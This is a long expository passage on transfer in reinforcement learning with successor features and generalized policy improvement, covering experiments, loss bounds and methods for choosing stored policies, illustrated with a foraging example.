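In the main version, the designers supplied the four features. In another, the agent learned its features from data that a Q-learner had collected in the first 20 tasks. Barreto and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the rewards of all 20 tasks at once. Each task had its own output, but all the outputs shared a single hidden layer, so that layer had to represent what the tasks had in common. Its units became the features for the remaining 230 tasks. Most moves bring no reward, so the experimenters discarded three quarters of the unrewarded ones to keep them from outweighing the rewarded ones.

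Agents with learned features also collected more than twice as much reward as policy reuse, even though they were credited with none during the first 20 tasks. They seemed to reach good performance faster than the agent with the exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because the learned features were active over most of the floor plan, which gave the agent something to learn from on almost every move, while the exact features were zero except at the objects and the goal.

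This only partly removes one of the designers' contributions. The right features were easy to find because the network's inputs included a list of which objects the agent had already picked up, before and after each move, and the exact features can be computed from the change in that list. Those features also stayed right for the later tasks, whose rewards depended on the same three classes as the first 20.

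The method also worked with imperfect features. The experimenters added 15 worthless objects in six more classes, which gave the agent six useless quantities to predict. In some runs they added random noise to every feature. Both changes lowered the returns gradually.

The 250 tasks differed only in three numbers, the rewards for the three classes of object. Each class is either good or bad, so there are only eight patterns of good and bad, and an agent has about a 99% chance of meeting all eight within its first 50 tasks. After that, a new task differed from some earlier one only in how good or bad the objects were. This can still change the best route, since crossing a slightly bad object may be worth the time it saves. The four rooms therefore do test trade-offs between competing goals, but mostly with relative rewards close to those in earlier tasks.

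### An arm that reaches for untrained targets

The second experiment used separate tasks for training and testing. The agent had to move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm to a target by applying one of three torques to each joint. The reward at every step was 1 minus the distance between the tip and the target. The agent trained on four of 12 targets, for 200,000 steps each, and was tested on the other eight.

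The agent had a separate neural network for each of the four training tasks. For each action, a network predicted 12 discounted totals, one for each feature. Every step of experience updated all four networks, whichever target the arm was reaching for. The environment supplied the feature weights, so the agent didn't have to infer them from rewards.

On each training target, the agent soon performed nearly as well as DQN, a standard neural-network form of Q-learning, did when trained on that target alone. The agent also improved on the other targets, including the eight test targets. Unlike the four-room results, the test-target results were zero-shot, because the agent had no dedicated policy for any of those targets and did no learning on them.

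Two details of the design limit how new the test targets were. First, the 12 features were the distances to all 12 targets, again subtracted from 1. While the agent practised reaching for its first target, its networks were therefore already learning how close each policy would bring the arm to the test targets, even though the agent had never received a reward for reaching them.

Second, each task's weights were *one-hot*, with a 1 on one distance and 0 on the other eleven. All four training tasks, and any mixture of them, therefore had zero weight on the eight test distances. Equal hunger and thirst lies between the forager's two training conditions, but no test task here lay between training tasks, so the agent had to extrapolate to new weights.

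The test tasks were still within the span of the agent's features, though, since some choice of weights expressed each one exactly. A target at a thirteenth spot would have fallen outside that span, because a weighted sum of the 12 distances might approximate the distance to the new spot but would not match it everywhere. The agent would then score its stored policies incorrectly. This differs from a task whose weights are merely far from the training weights, where the agent can still score its policies correctly but they may all be poor choices for the task.

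The arm was also an easy case for recombination. With a discount of 0.9 and 50 steps per second, a reward one second ahead counts for only about half a percent of its value, so each score depends mostly on the next fraction of a second. The agent could also switch policies at every step. To reach a spot between two training targets, it could head for one and turn towards the other when it got close. The reward changed with every small movement, so the agent didn't need to look far ahead. The forager missed the melons because both its stored policies would have turned back first. An arm with a discount closer to 1 and rewards only at the target might have failed in a similar way.

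Because the weights were one-hot, the arm had only one goal at a time. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can pursue a goal it has not practised, but it doesn't test trade-offs between goals.

### A bound based on the nearest stored task

Barreto and colleagues also proved that an agent should do well on a new task if it has already solved a similar one. Suppose that every stored policy is optimal for the task on which the agent learned it, and write w_j for the weights of stored task j. On a new task with weights w, the GPI policy π satisfies

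Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

Here Q* is the best possible action value on the new task, ‖w − w_j‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights, and φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector any step can produce. ε is the largest error in the scores, as in the GPI theorem.

The proof compares the new task with the nearest stored one. Suppose their rewards never differ by more than δ on any step. The discounted differences then sum to at most δ/(1 − γ) over an infinite future. The best possible returns on the two tasks differ by at most this much, and so do the stored policy's returns on them. The stored policy therefore falls short of the best return on the new task by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). By the GPI theorem, the GPI policy does at least as well as the stored policy, apart from the error term. The last step replaces δ with φ_max times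 the distance between the weights, which is never smaller than δ.

For the forager with weights (0.5, 0.5), the nearest stored weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each about 0.707 away. The forager's longest feature vector has length 1, its discount is 0.9 and its scores are exact, so the bound is 20 × 0.707, or about 14.1. The actual loss was 0.18. The best plan earns only 0.63, so even a forager that stayed at S and earned nothing would satisfy the bound.

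Most of the slack comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ), which allows for the rewards to differ at every step, but the forager is rewarded only once a day. The rewards for its new and old tasks differ by at most 0.5. Counting that difference once instead of at every step would lower the limit from 14.1 to 1, which is still more than the forager could lose.

The bound is no more informative for the arm. With one-hot weights, every test task is √2 away from every training task, so the limit on the loss is at least 28, while no policy can earn more than 10. The distance between weights also does not depend on where the targets are, so a test target right next to a training target counts as just as far away as one on the opposite side. The step of the proof that uses δ gives a tighter limit here, because the distances from the tip to two targets cannot differ by more than the gap between the targets.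 For a test target 0.05 away from a training target, the loss is at most 1.

Changing the scale of the weights causes a similar problem. A forager with weights (10, 0) should do exactly what it learned to do with (1, 0), but the bound allows a loss of 180. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) avoids this by considering only weight vectors of one length, since rescaling a reward doesn't change which policy is best. It also makes the broader criticism that GPI's guarantee leaves unclear how much improvement to expect on different tasks.

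This loose guarantee is still useful. It rules out sudden failures on tasks close to the stored ones, because the possible loss shrinks steadily to zero as the tasks get closer and the errors get smaller. It also gives a rough rule for managing memory. Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from all the stored ones. But the bound is a poor guide to how many policies an agent needs. To use it to guarantee that the forager never loses more than 0.18, whatever its mixture of hunger and thirst, we would have to store 79 evenly spaced policies, when three are enough to lose nothing. The bound also allows the forager to starve, so we need experiments or a sharper bound to support a claim that an agent will cope with a particular new task.

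*Policy Caches with Successor Features* (Nemecek and Parr, 2021) gives an upper bound on the return any policy can earn on a new task. It applies when the new weights are a sum of stored weights with no negative multipliers. The forager's weights qualify because they are half of (1, 0) plus half of (0, 1), so no policy can earn more on the new task than half the best possible return for food plus half the best possible return for water. For going left from S, this bound is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.729, or about 0.81, and it is no higher for the other moves. The same sum misled the forager with separate goal modules because it was too high, but an upper bound can be higher than the true value. GPI guarantees at least 0.45, so the forager can lose at most about 0.36. Nemecek and Parr use such bounds to decide whether an agent should rely on its stored policies or learn a new one. The forager would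 keep its two policies if it were willing to lose 0.4, but would learn a new one if it were willing to lose only 0.2.

*Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) extended the ceiling to negative multipliers, which arise when an agent that learned to approach something now has to avoid it. For a goal with a negative multiplier, the extended ceiling uses the lowest possible return instead of the highest. It still doesn't cover the arm's test tasks, because no combination of the four training tasks, even with negative multipliers, puts any weight on a test distance.

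### Errors in the learned successor features

The forager's scores were exact, but the arm's networks had to estimate theirs, so for the arm the error term ε matters too.

When the dynamics stay the same, the bound in *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) has the same form as the one above, with ε replaced by ‖w‖ρ. Here ‖w‖ is the length of the new weight vector and ρ is the worst error in the learned successor features. If the forager overestimated both food and water by 0.01, ρ would be about 0.014 and the bound would rise by 0.2, which is more than the forager's whole loss at S.

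Some newer methods replace the store with a single network that takes any weights as input and estimates the successor features of a policy suited to them. These methods have no nearest stored task, and *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for one of this type that depends only on the size of the weights, the discount and the worst error in the estimated successor features. Distant tasks are no easier, though, because, as Kim and colleagues point out, such networks can make large errors on weights far from those they trained on. This can happen, for instance, when an agent trained to approach certain places must avoid them. Kim and colleagues address this by keeping the network's estimates between lower and upper limits that the training tasks provide, which clearly improved on ordinary GPI in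 three environments, including a version of the arm.

The usual way of learning successor features may introduce errors. The learner shifts each prediction towards a target that depends on its own prediction for the next step, but it treats that target as fixed. With neural networks, this can make the predictions oscillate or diverge. In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) adjust the network through both the prediction and the target, so that the two move towards each other.

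The tests compared the two ways of learning in a four-room grid, an arm task and three mazes. After training on all the tasks in an environment, agents that learned them one at a time in the new way earned a reward of 3.38 per episode in the four rooms, against 0.41 for the usual method. With the arm, they earned 71.7 against 38.7, and in the mazes they earned 24 to 39% more. Their *Bellman residual*, the mismatch between predictions and targets, was 5 to 46 times smaller.

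These are large gains, but they come from only three runs per method, and the agents were evaluated on the tasks they had trained on. The experiments therefore show that agents retained and reused what they had learned, but not that they could handle unseen tasks. The Bellman residual is also different from ε. The residual measures how well the network's predictions agree with one another, averaged over a sample of moves, whereas ε is the largest gap between any score and its true value. Small disagreements can add up to a large error over many steps. In the largest maze, one variant of the new method had a higher residual than the usual method, 0.230 against 0.167, but still earned more.

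Even ε is an imperfect guide to behaviour, because GPI depends only on which action scores highest. If all the forager's scores were too high by 5, the bound would rise by 100, but the forager would behave the same way. Nikulski and colleagues found a milder case when they tested four learners on a small grid. The learner with the largest average error in its action values chose the best action in 91.3% of states, more often than two of the other three.

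## Goals that the features cannot express: experiments in three-dimensional environments

In the four rooms and with the arm, every reward was a weighted sum of the designers' features. Suppose the forager in the three corridors now wants warmth. The sun reaches only the melon patch at C, so arriving there gives a reward of 1, and arriving at the berries or the pool gives 0. The forager's features are still food and water, and no weighted sum of them gives these rewards. To predict 0 at both the berries and the pool, both weights would have to be 0, but then the predicted reward at the melons would also be 0.

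The forager can still look for the weights that come closest. The usual method is *least squares*, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. Counting each of the three places once, the sum is

w₁² + w₂² + (0.7w₁ + 0.7w₂ − 1)²

and it is smallest when both weights are 0.354.

| Place | Features (food, water) | True warmth | Predicted warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, berries | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.354 |
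| B, pool | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.354 |
| C, melons | (0.7, 0.7) | 1 | 0.495 |

The fitted weights rank the three places correctly, but they halve the value of the melons and give positive value to the other two places, which are worth nothing. With these weights, a forager that has stored only the food seeker and the water seeker scores going left or right from S at 0.318 and entering the middle corridor at 0.258. It therefore walks to the berries or the pool and earns nothing, when the best plan would have earned 0.9.

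With the third policy, which the forager learned under equal needs, the middle corridor scores 0.445. The forager goes to C and earns the full 0.9. Its features express warmth no better than before, but it succeeds because warmth happens to be where food and water are found together.

If the warmth moves to a sunny rock at the end of a fourth corridor, with neither food nor water, the rock's features are (0, 0), so every choice of weights predicts a reward of 0 there. The berries, the pool and the melons are all cold, so the fitted weights are zero and all actions score the same. A forager that learns its weights step by step changes each one in proportion to the prediction error times the value of the corresponding feature. At the rock the error is 1, but both features are 0, so the weights don't change however often the forager warms itself.

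### A guarantee for any reward

The distance bound from the four-room work covers only rewards in the span of the features. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended it to every task with the same states, actions, dynamics and discount. Write r for the true reward and r_i for a stand-in that the agent uses to score its policies, such as the fitted 0.354, 0.354 and 0.495. Each stored policy is optimal for some reward r_j. The GPI policy π, computed with the stand-in, then satisfies

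‖Q* − Q^π‖ ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (‖r − r_i‖ + min_j ‖r_i − r_j‖ + ε)

where Q* and Q^π are action values under the true reward, and the double bars stand for the largest gap anywhere. ‖r − r_i‖ is the part of the reward that the features miss, measured on the worst single step. The middle term is the gap between the stand-in and the nearest stored task, and ε is again the largest error in the scores. If the features can express the reward exactly, the first term is 0 and the earlier guarantee returns.

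The proof adds two steps to the earlier one, from the true task to the stand-in and back. Replacing the true reward r with the stand-in r_i changes the best possible return by at most ‖r − r_i‖/(1 − γ). The earlier bound limits how much return the GPI policy loses on the stand-in. Switching back to the true reward changes the GPI policy's return by at most ‖r − r_i‖/(1 − γ) again, so the missed part is multiplied by 2 in the final bound.

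For the forager that wants the warmth at C, the fit's largest error is at the melons, where it is 0.505 too low. Rescaling a stored task's reward doesn't change its best policy, so we can choose the scale that brings it closest to the stand-in. With the two seekers, the middle term is then 0.354 and the limit on the loss is about 17. With the third policy, the middle term is 0 and the limit is about 10, although the forager loses nothing. For the warmth at the rock, the features capture none of the reward and the limit is 20. But with a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, every policy earns between 0 and 10, so no loss can exceed 10 and the theorem, though true, rules out nothing in this case.

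This theorem depends on the largest miss, which least squares does not minimise. Weights of (0.417, 0.417) would reduce the largest miss to 0.417. Di Ventura and colleagues prove a version for finite environments that uses the straight-line distance between the two rewards, which least squares does minimise when every step counts equally. But that distance is never smaller than the largest miss, so the same fitted weights give a looser limit, about 14 instead of 10 for the forager with three policies.

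### Training rewards as features

The theorem allows any features, but the part of the reward they cannot express should be small for the tasks the agent will face. In 2016, Barreto and colleagues learned features by predicting the rewards of earlier tasks. Two years later, they showed that the agent can skip this step and use the training rewards as the features.

Suppose the forager has trained on thirst, with reward r₁ = food + 3 × water, and on hunger, with reward r₂ = 3 × food + water. It was given only these two rewards, not the separate amounts of food and water. But the amount of food equals (3r₂ − r₁)/8, and the amount of water equals (3r₁ − r₂)/8. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) on food and water, which represent equal needs, are therefore equivalent to weights of (1/8, 1/8) on r₁ and r₂.

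In general, if the training rewards are r = Wφ for some hidden features φ, and W has as many linearly independent rows as there are features, the agent can recover φ from r with a linear formula. Any weighted sum of the features is then also a weighted sum of the training rewards. If the forager had trained on thirst and double thirst, with weights (1, 3) and (2, 6), the second reward would always be twice the first, and the forager could not separate food from water.

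Each entry of the successor features ψ is now the ordinary action value of one stored policy on one training task, such as the value of the hunger policy on the thirst task.

If an agent uses neural networks to learn its features and successor features together, the training target for ψ changes whenever the features change. The features in turn depend on the data, which depend on how the agent behaves. Barreto and colleagues found this circular dependence unstable in practice. With rewards as features, the agent can train ψ on the rewards it actually receives, so errors in its model of the rewards don't build up in ψ. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) reports similar trouble with joint learning, and adds that large learned weights make it worse by magnifying errors in ψ.

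Using rewards as features means that designers don't have to list the features themselves, but it doesn't expand the range of goals the agent can express. If a forager has trained only on hunger and thirst, its features still can't express the goal of keeping warm.

### Collecting objects from a first-person view

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional room built with DeepMind Lab, a platform for first-person games. The room held five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent picked up an object by walking into it, and another of the same type then appeared at a random spot. An episode lasted one minute. The agent saw only an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own viewpoint, so it had to remember earlier images to work out where things were.

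A task was a list of four numbers, one reward for each type of object. In each of the four training tasks, one type was worth 1 and the others 0. The nine test tasks had only positive rewards, only negative rewards or a mixture. In the task (1, −1, 0, 0), for example, the agent should collect televisions and avoid balls.

One network turned the images and past actions into a summary of the situation. Separate blocks on top of it predicted the four training rewards and the successor features of the four stored policies. On a test task, the "transfer" version of the agent only fitted the weights to the rewards it received and acted by GPI. The "continual" version also learned a policy for the test task and included it with the stored policies in GPI.

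The three baselines used a standard form of Q-learning with the same architecture and distributed training. The first kept the summary learned on the training tasks fixed and learned new action values on top of it. The second could also adjust the summary, and the third learned everything from scratch. The researchers ran each agent 10 times, trying three learning rates for the last two baselines and two for every other agent.

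The transfer agent performed well on the test tasks almost immediately, although the environment takes hundreds of millions of steps to master. On some tasks the baselines eventually matched or surpassed it. The continual agent started equally well, kept improving, and beat the other methods on almost all the tasks.

The transfer agent also did well on tasks with negative rewards, sometimes much better than the baselines, although no object had given it a negative reward during training. The policy for televisions, for example, had no reason to avoid balls, but its stored successor features predict the balls it would run into. When balls carry a negative reward, any step that leads towards them gets a lower score, so the agent can go round them or briefly switch to another policy.

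Recombining the stored policies worked less well when some rewards were negative. When all the rewards were positive, the transfer and continual agents performed almost equally well. In the run whose choices Barreto and colleagues examined, GPI kept alternating among the four stored policies and soon rarely used the new one. With some negative rewards, GPI gradually came to rely on the new policy, and the continual agent came to outperform the transfer agent. The stored policies had all learned to seek objects but not to avoid them.

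The test weights differed from the training weights in sign as well as size, which makes this test harder than most of the later tasks in the four rooms. The room, the four types of object and the way the agent moved were the same as in training, and the four training rewards could express every test task exactly.

### Training tasks that leave something out

Barreto and colleagues then removed that last advantage by replacing the training tasks with (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The last is the sum of the first two, so only three of the four rewards are linearly independent, and any weighted sum of them gives hats and balloons the same value. The test tasks gave hats and balloons different values. The change hurt performance on some tasks but in general had no strong effect, which the researchers took as a sign that performance declines smoothly outside the span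 of the training rewards.

The features capture some tasks better than others. If hats are worth 1 and balloons 0.8, and the agent collects about as many of each, it will fit a value near 0.9 to both. This is off by about 0.1 per object, so the agent will probably behave much as it should. If hats are worth 1 and balloons −1, the fitted value is near 0, and the agent cannot tell from the scores which to pick up.

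Even in this harder case, the features respond to every object in the room. The agent detects hats and balloons but can't assign them different values, though it can still express the rewards for televisions and balls exactly. The forager's warm rock corresponds to a fifth type of object that had never earned a reward in training. The experiment didn't include such an object. Its results suggest that performance declines gradually when the features can't distinguish between some objects, but they don't show what happens when the features miss a goal entirely.

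Barreto and colleagues also point out that a good set of features doesn't guarantee a good set of policies. Suppose each training task had punished the agent for picking up one type of object. The training rewards would have the same span as before, but standing still would be an optimal policy in all four tasks. If objects then became valuable, GPI could improve very little on policies that all stand still. Barreto and colleagues left open how to design a "behavioural basis", a set of policies that serves many tasks well. The forager with three policies is the reverse case, since it found the warmth at C even though its features couldn't express it.

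### One network for many policies

An agent that stores separate policies also doesn't use the fact that similar weights often call for similar behaviour. *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that successor features can be used to evaluate a given policy under any weights, but with GPI alone they can't cover all the policies an agent might need.

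To fill it, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, trained one network for many policies. They identify each policy by the weights z for which it is optimal. The network takes z as an extra input and outputs ψ(s, a, z), the successor features of that policy, and the score on a task with weights w is

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

Here z determines which policy's behaviour the network predicts, and w determines how the results are valued. An older design, the *universal value function approximator*, takes a single set of task weights as input and outputs action values directly, so it can't score the policy for one task on another task.

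With separate inputs, an agent can apply GPI to any set of policies by choosing the values of z. It can use only the new task's weights and rely on the network's estimate of the best policy for them, use the training tasks' weights, which gives ordinary GPI over stored policies, or use both. Each step of experience includes the features it produced, so the agent can use it to train the predictions for any z, including values whose policies it has never followed.

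The choice of weights is a compromise between two sources of loss. The network predicts the policies for the training weights well, but those weights may be far from the new task. Using the new task's own weights removes that distance, but the network may predict their policy badly. Borsa and colleagues give a bound with one term for each source of loss. As printed, it applies the factor 2/(1 − γ) only to the distance, but the factor should also multiply the prediction error, as it does in the theorem they build on. Suppose that one action earns 1 each time the agent takes it and the other earns nothing. At a discount of 0.9, the first action is worth 10 and the second is worth 9, because the agent can switch to the better action after one bad step. Prediction errors just above 0.5 could make the agent pick the bad action every time and lose all 10, about 20 times the error.

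Their small example resembles the forager's corridors. The agent is a traveller in a city with one excellent café and one excellent restaurant. Five other places offer both coffee and food in different proportions, but she must explore to find them, which carries a small penalty. She trains on two tasks, wanting only coffee and wanting only food. Both stored policies would still go to the café or the restaurant after exploring, so under ordinary GPI exploring only adds the penalty, and she never does it. If she wants coffee and food equally, with a weight of 0.707 on each, she earns 0.707 with GPI. Exploring and then choosing the place with an even balance would earn 0.929.

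The universal network came close to the best possible return, even when coffee and food were weighted equally, the mixture farthest from the two training tasks and hardest for both older methods. However, the test mixtures weren't entirely new to the network, because it was trained to predict policies for weights drawn at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, which included the test weights. The agent had collected its experience while pursuing only coffee or only food, but it had already used that experience to learn how to pursue both.

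### Near and distant weights in the three-dimensional room

Borsa and colleagues also used the room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. They gave the agent the four features directly and supplied the weights at test time, so it didn't have to discover what distinguished the tasks or infer the rewards. The agent trained on the same four one-object tasks. At regular intervals the researchers froze the network and let the agent play 20 one-minute episodes on each test task.

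Some test tasks were close to the training tasks. For example, the weights (0, 0.9, 0, 0.1) are only 0.14 from (0, 1, 0, 0). Others were much farther away, such as (1, −1, 0, 0), at a distance of 1. In the main experiment, the network was trained on policies whose weights were close to those of the training tasks.

All the agents generalised fairly well, including to tasks with negative rewards. The agents with successor features did considerably better than two versions of the older design, which had to learn how values depend on the weights without a built-in assumption that rewards are weighted sums. Among the agents with successor features, the best choices of z included the training weights. Adding the new weights to them sometimes made performance worse, especially on tasks with negative rewards. Borsa and colleagues think this is very likely due to errors in the network's predictions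 for those unfamiliar weights. Because GPI takes a maximum over policies, overestimating the value of just one can lead to a bad choice.

In a further experiment, the network was trained on policies for a much wider spread of weights, while the agent still pursued only the four training tasks. Relying on the new weights alone now worked almost as well as GPI over the training policies, though this comparison used three runs instead of ten. The result suggests that the network had handled distant weights poorly because it had been trained on too few policies near them, and that it could learn such policies without the agent ever acting on them. But the wider training also makes the test weights less new to the network, so part of the improvement comes from preparing for the test tasks in advance.

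### Whether the guarantee answers the objection

Barreto and colleagues present their 2018 theorem as relaxing the restriction that an agent with fixed features can pursue only the goals those features express. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) argues instead that successor features approximate action values well only when the reward is a weighted sum of the features, which limits their use for arbitrary rewards.

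The two claims are compatible, and the second matters more to the objection. Outside the span, the agent still maximises the stand-in reward. The theorem bounds the resulting loss, and the bound grows in proportion to the part of the true reward that the stand-in misses. When that part is small, the bound is useful because it rules out a sudden drop in performance. For a goal like the warm rock, the bound is loose enough to hold even if the agent ignores the goal completely.

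The forager could notice that something is wrong, because each time it reaches the rock it predicts a reward of 0 and receives 1, and no change of weights reduces the error. This persistent error is a sign that it needs another feature, but neither the theorem nor the fitting of weights provides one.

A designer could try to avoid the problem by supplying very fine features from the start. Di Ventura and colleagues measured the effect of finer features in a four-room grid of 104 cells, with a discount of 0.95. They divided the floor into blocks, from 9 large ones to 104 single cells, and used one yes-or-no feature per block. As the blocks became smaller, the part of the reward that the features could not express shrank to zero. But the same few stored policies had to cover a much larger space of possible weights, and the loss term for lacking a suitable policy grew. For single networks, the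 errors in ψ also grew. Across the methods they compared, the total stayed about the same. These totals are sums of terms in the bounds and don't measure lost reward directly, but they show that finer features reduce one source of error while increasing others.

The same thing happens to the forager if it has one feature for arriving at each of A, B and C. It can express warmth at C exactly, with weights (0, 0, 1). But both seekers would turn back from the middle corridor, so neither ever reaches C from S, and every move from S scores 0. If the forager breaks ties at random, it reaches the warmth on half its days, because it goes on to C whenever it enters the middle corridor. To get there every day, it needs a stored policy that goes to the melons.

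## Choosing which behaviours to store and reweighting them from moment to moment

The forager misses the melons when its store contains only the two seekers, and adding a third policy fixes this. The missing policy is easy to spot on such a small map, but in a larger environment designers need a method for choosing which tasks an agent should practise so that its stored policies work well under any weights. They can also try to get better results from a small store by correcting its scores or by adding a learned controller that changes the weights as the agent moves.

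### Correcting the sum of separate values

Adding up the values of separate goal modules counts rewards that the forager can't collect together. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018), Hunt and colleagues keep a weighted sum of this kind but subtract a correction that depends on how far the stored policies diverge later on.

Suppose the forager is at S with equal needs. The weighted sum of the two seekers' values is about 0.81 for going left or right and 0.73 for the middle. After a step to the left, the most the forager can get is 0.51, by turning round and going to the melons. After a step into the middle, it can get 0.63. So the sum is too high by 0.30 on the left and 0.10 in the middle, and subtracting these errors makes the middle corridor the best choice. The error is larger on the left because the seekers choose different actions as soon as they reach L,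 where one goes on and the other turns back. In M they both turn back, and they choose different actions only once they are at S again.

The correction for equal needs is wrong for other mixtures of needs, so the agent has to learn either a correction for each mixture or a general rule for computing corrections. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) note in *The Option Keyboard* that the method can in principle reach the best possible performance if the agent knows in advance which weights it will need. A forager whose thirst changes unpredictably doesn't know these weights in advance.

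### Finding the policies that matter

Alegre and colleagues instead looked for a set of stored behaviours that needs no correction. Their 2022 algorithm adapts *optimistic linear support*, a method from the older work on problems with several objectives, and builds a convex coverage set by choosing one training task at a time.

Let f again be the weight on food and 1 − f the weight on water. From S, the food seeker earns 0.9f and the water seeker earns 0.9(1 − f). If we plot these values against f, each policy gives a straight line, and the value of the better policy follows the upper edge of the two lines. That edge changes slope at f = 0.5, where the lines cross. Alegre and colleagues call such a point a *corner weight*.

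The algorithm first trains on the extreme weights, where only one feature counts, and after that only on corner weights. These are enough because the gap between the best possible value and the value of the best stored policy is always largest at a corner or an extreme. Between two neighbouring corners, the value of the best stored policy is a straight line. The best possible value is the highest of many straight lines, one for each policy the agent could learn, so it can only bend upwards. If the gap is zero at both ends of an interval, it is therefore zero everywhere in between.

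When there are several corner weights, the algorithm begins with the one that has the largest potential gain. The best possible value there is unknown, so the algorithm computes a ceiling, the highest value consistent with what it has already learned. Alegre and colleagues proved that this is the same ceiling that Nemecek and Parr use. For the forager with equal weights, the ceiling is 0.9 over the whole day from S.

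The forager's training then goes as follows.

| Weights (food, water) | Best value from the store so far | Ceiling | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | none | none | Goes to the berries |
| (0, 1) | none | none | Goes to the pool |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.9 | Goes to the melons |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.63 | 0.738 | Nothing new |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.63 | 0.738 | Nothing new |

The third policy creates two new corners, one where the melons are worth exactly as much as the berries and one where they are worth exactly as much as the pool. Training on them brings no improvement, so the algorithm stops with three policies after five tasks. In general, the number of tasks grows at most in proportion to the number of policies in the complete set plus the number of its corners, which here is 3 + 2.

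A designer can also stop early and still guarantee a limit on the loss. After the first three tasks, the ceilings limit the forager's loss to 0.108 on any mixture. The bound based on the distance between weights is far looser.

Once the set is complete, GPI is optimal for every weighted sum, because the set contains a best policy for any weights and GPI never does worse than any policy in the set. This assumes that each round of training finds a best policy for its task. If training finds slightly worse policies, GPI is guaranteed only to be close to optimal.

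### Tests with weights between the training tasks

Alegre and colleagues compared their algorithm with two others. One chose training tasks at random, and the other, *worst-case policy iteration*, always trained on the weights for which the current store of behaviours obtained the least reward. Low reward is a poor guide to what an agent still has to learn, because a task may yield little reward even when the agent already does it perfectly.

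In the first environment, a submarine had to fetch a treasure on a 10-by-11 grid, and every move carried a penalty. The researchers tested each store on 64 weightings of the two features and repeated the experiment 30 times. The worst-case method stopped learning once it had solved the task with the lowest possible value, which left it with an inadequate store. After three rounds, optimistic linear support had stored three policies, which GPI could already combine into every policy in the complete convex coverage set. GPI couldn't combine the forager's two seekers in this way, so how much it can recover from an incomplete store depends a good deal on the environment.

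In a version of the four rooms with three classes of object, the worst-case method led for the first five rounds but then stopped improving, while optimistic linear support kept improving. In a robot-arm task with four targets, optimistic linear support had a complete solution after five rounds. The other two methods came close but hadn't matched it after 15 rounds.

The arm's test is harder in one respect than the one Barreto and colleagues used in 2016, where every test task had a single target. The arm's test weights were spread over mixtures of the four targets, so it had to find positions that were a good compromise between them. The researchers also measured how much recombination helped by comparing GPI with an agent that picked the best single stored policy for each task. GPI was clearly better until the fifth round, when the store was complete. After that, combining policies added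 little.

In a final experiment, the weights changed to a new random mixture every 10,000 steps. The agent with the completed store always earned at least as much reward as its competitors, with no further learning of behaviour. A standard deep Q-learning agent had to relearn its values after each change and struggled to keep up.

### More features, many more policies

The number of policies in a convex coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a forager can make ten side trips, each of which brings one unit of a different resource and takes one unit of time. If we ignore discounting, it should make exactly those trips whose resource has a larger weight than the time they take. Any selection of trips is best for some weights, so the complete set has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and an eleventh trip would double that number.

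Storing all of them seems wasteful, since they are built from the same ten trips. In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, Safa Alver and Doina Precup proposed storing far fewer policies. For n features, their agent learns n policies. It trains each one with a positive weight on one feature and negative weights on the rest, so that the policy collects that feature and avoids the others.

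Alver and Precup proved that GPI over these policies earns the highest possible total reward for any weights, under three conditions. The dynamics must be deterministic, the agent must be able to collect all of each feature without touching the others, and rewards must not lose value with delay. Under the last condition, a slow route earns as much as a quick one that collects the same things, so their result doesn't guarantee a quick route.

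They tested the idea on a 10-by-10 grid with two types of item. Two policies, each seeking one type and avoiding the other, did well on all 17 weightings tested. The more common pair, trained with a weight of 1 on one type and 0 on the other, failed when one type was good and the other bad. Those policies had never learned to avoid anything, which was also the weakness of the stored policies in the three-dimensional room. Adding more policies to the first pair made no difference.

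When Alegre and colleagues tried this store in their four rooms, it performed poorly. They attributed this to the discount, which the proof excludes. The store wouldn't help our forager either. The melons contain both food and water, so the forager can't collect one without the other. Training with weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) produces the same two seekers as before.

### Changing the weights from state to state

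In all of these methods, the agent scores its stored policies with the weights of its current task and keeps those weights until the task changes. The *option keyboard* of Barreto and colleagues adds a controller, written ω, that chooses the weights according to the state. The agent then selects actions by GPI with the controller's weights:

π(s) = the action a that maximises max_i ψ^π_i(s, a)·ω(s)

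If the controller always returns the task's own weights, the method is ordinary GPI. The controller can also return weights that don't match what the agent needs, if they lead to better actions.

We can see the advantage by moving the berry bush to the far end of the middle corridor, so that the forager can reach either the berries or the melons from M. The left corridor is now empty, and the pool is still on the right. If the weights are (0.45, 0.55), GPI with the two stored seekers scores the middle corridor at 0.405 and the right corridor at 0.495. The forager goes to the pool and misses the melons, which are worth 0.63. A controller can do better by using weights of (1, 0) at S, as if only food mattered. The middle corridor then scores 0.9 and the right 0.729, so the forager enters the middle corridor. At M, the controller returns to the true weights, and the forager takes the melons.

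The food seeker never eats the melons on its way from S, but it enters their corridor, which is all the controller needs. The forager reaches a better compromise with the same two policies. But the controller had to learn which weights to use at S, and it could do so only from experience of the new task or from earlier training on similar mixtures.

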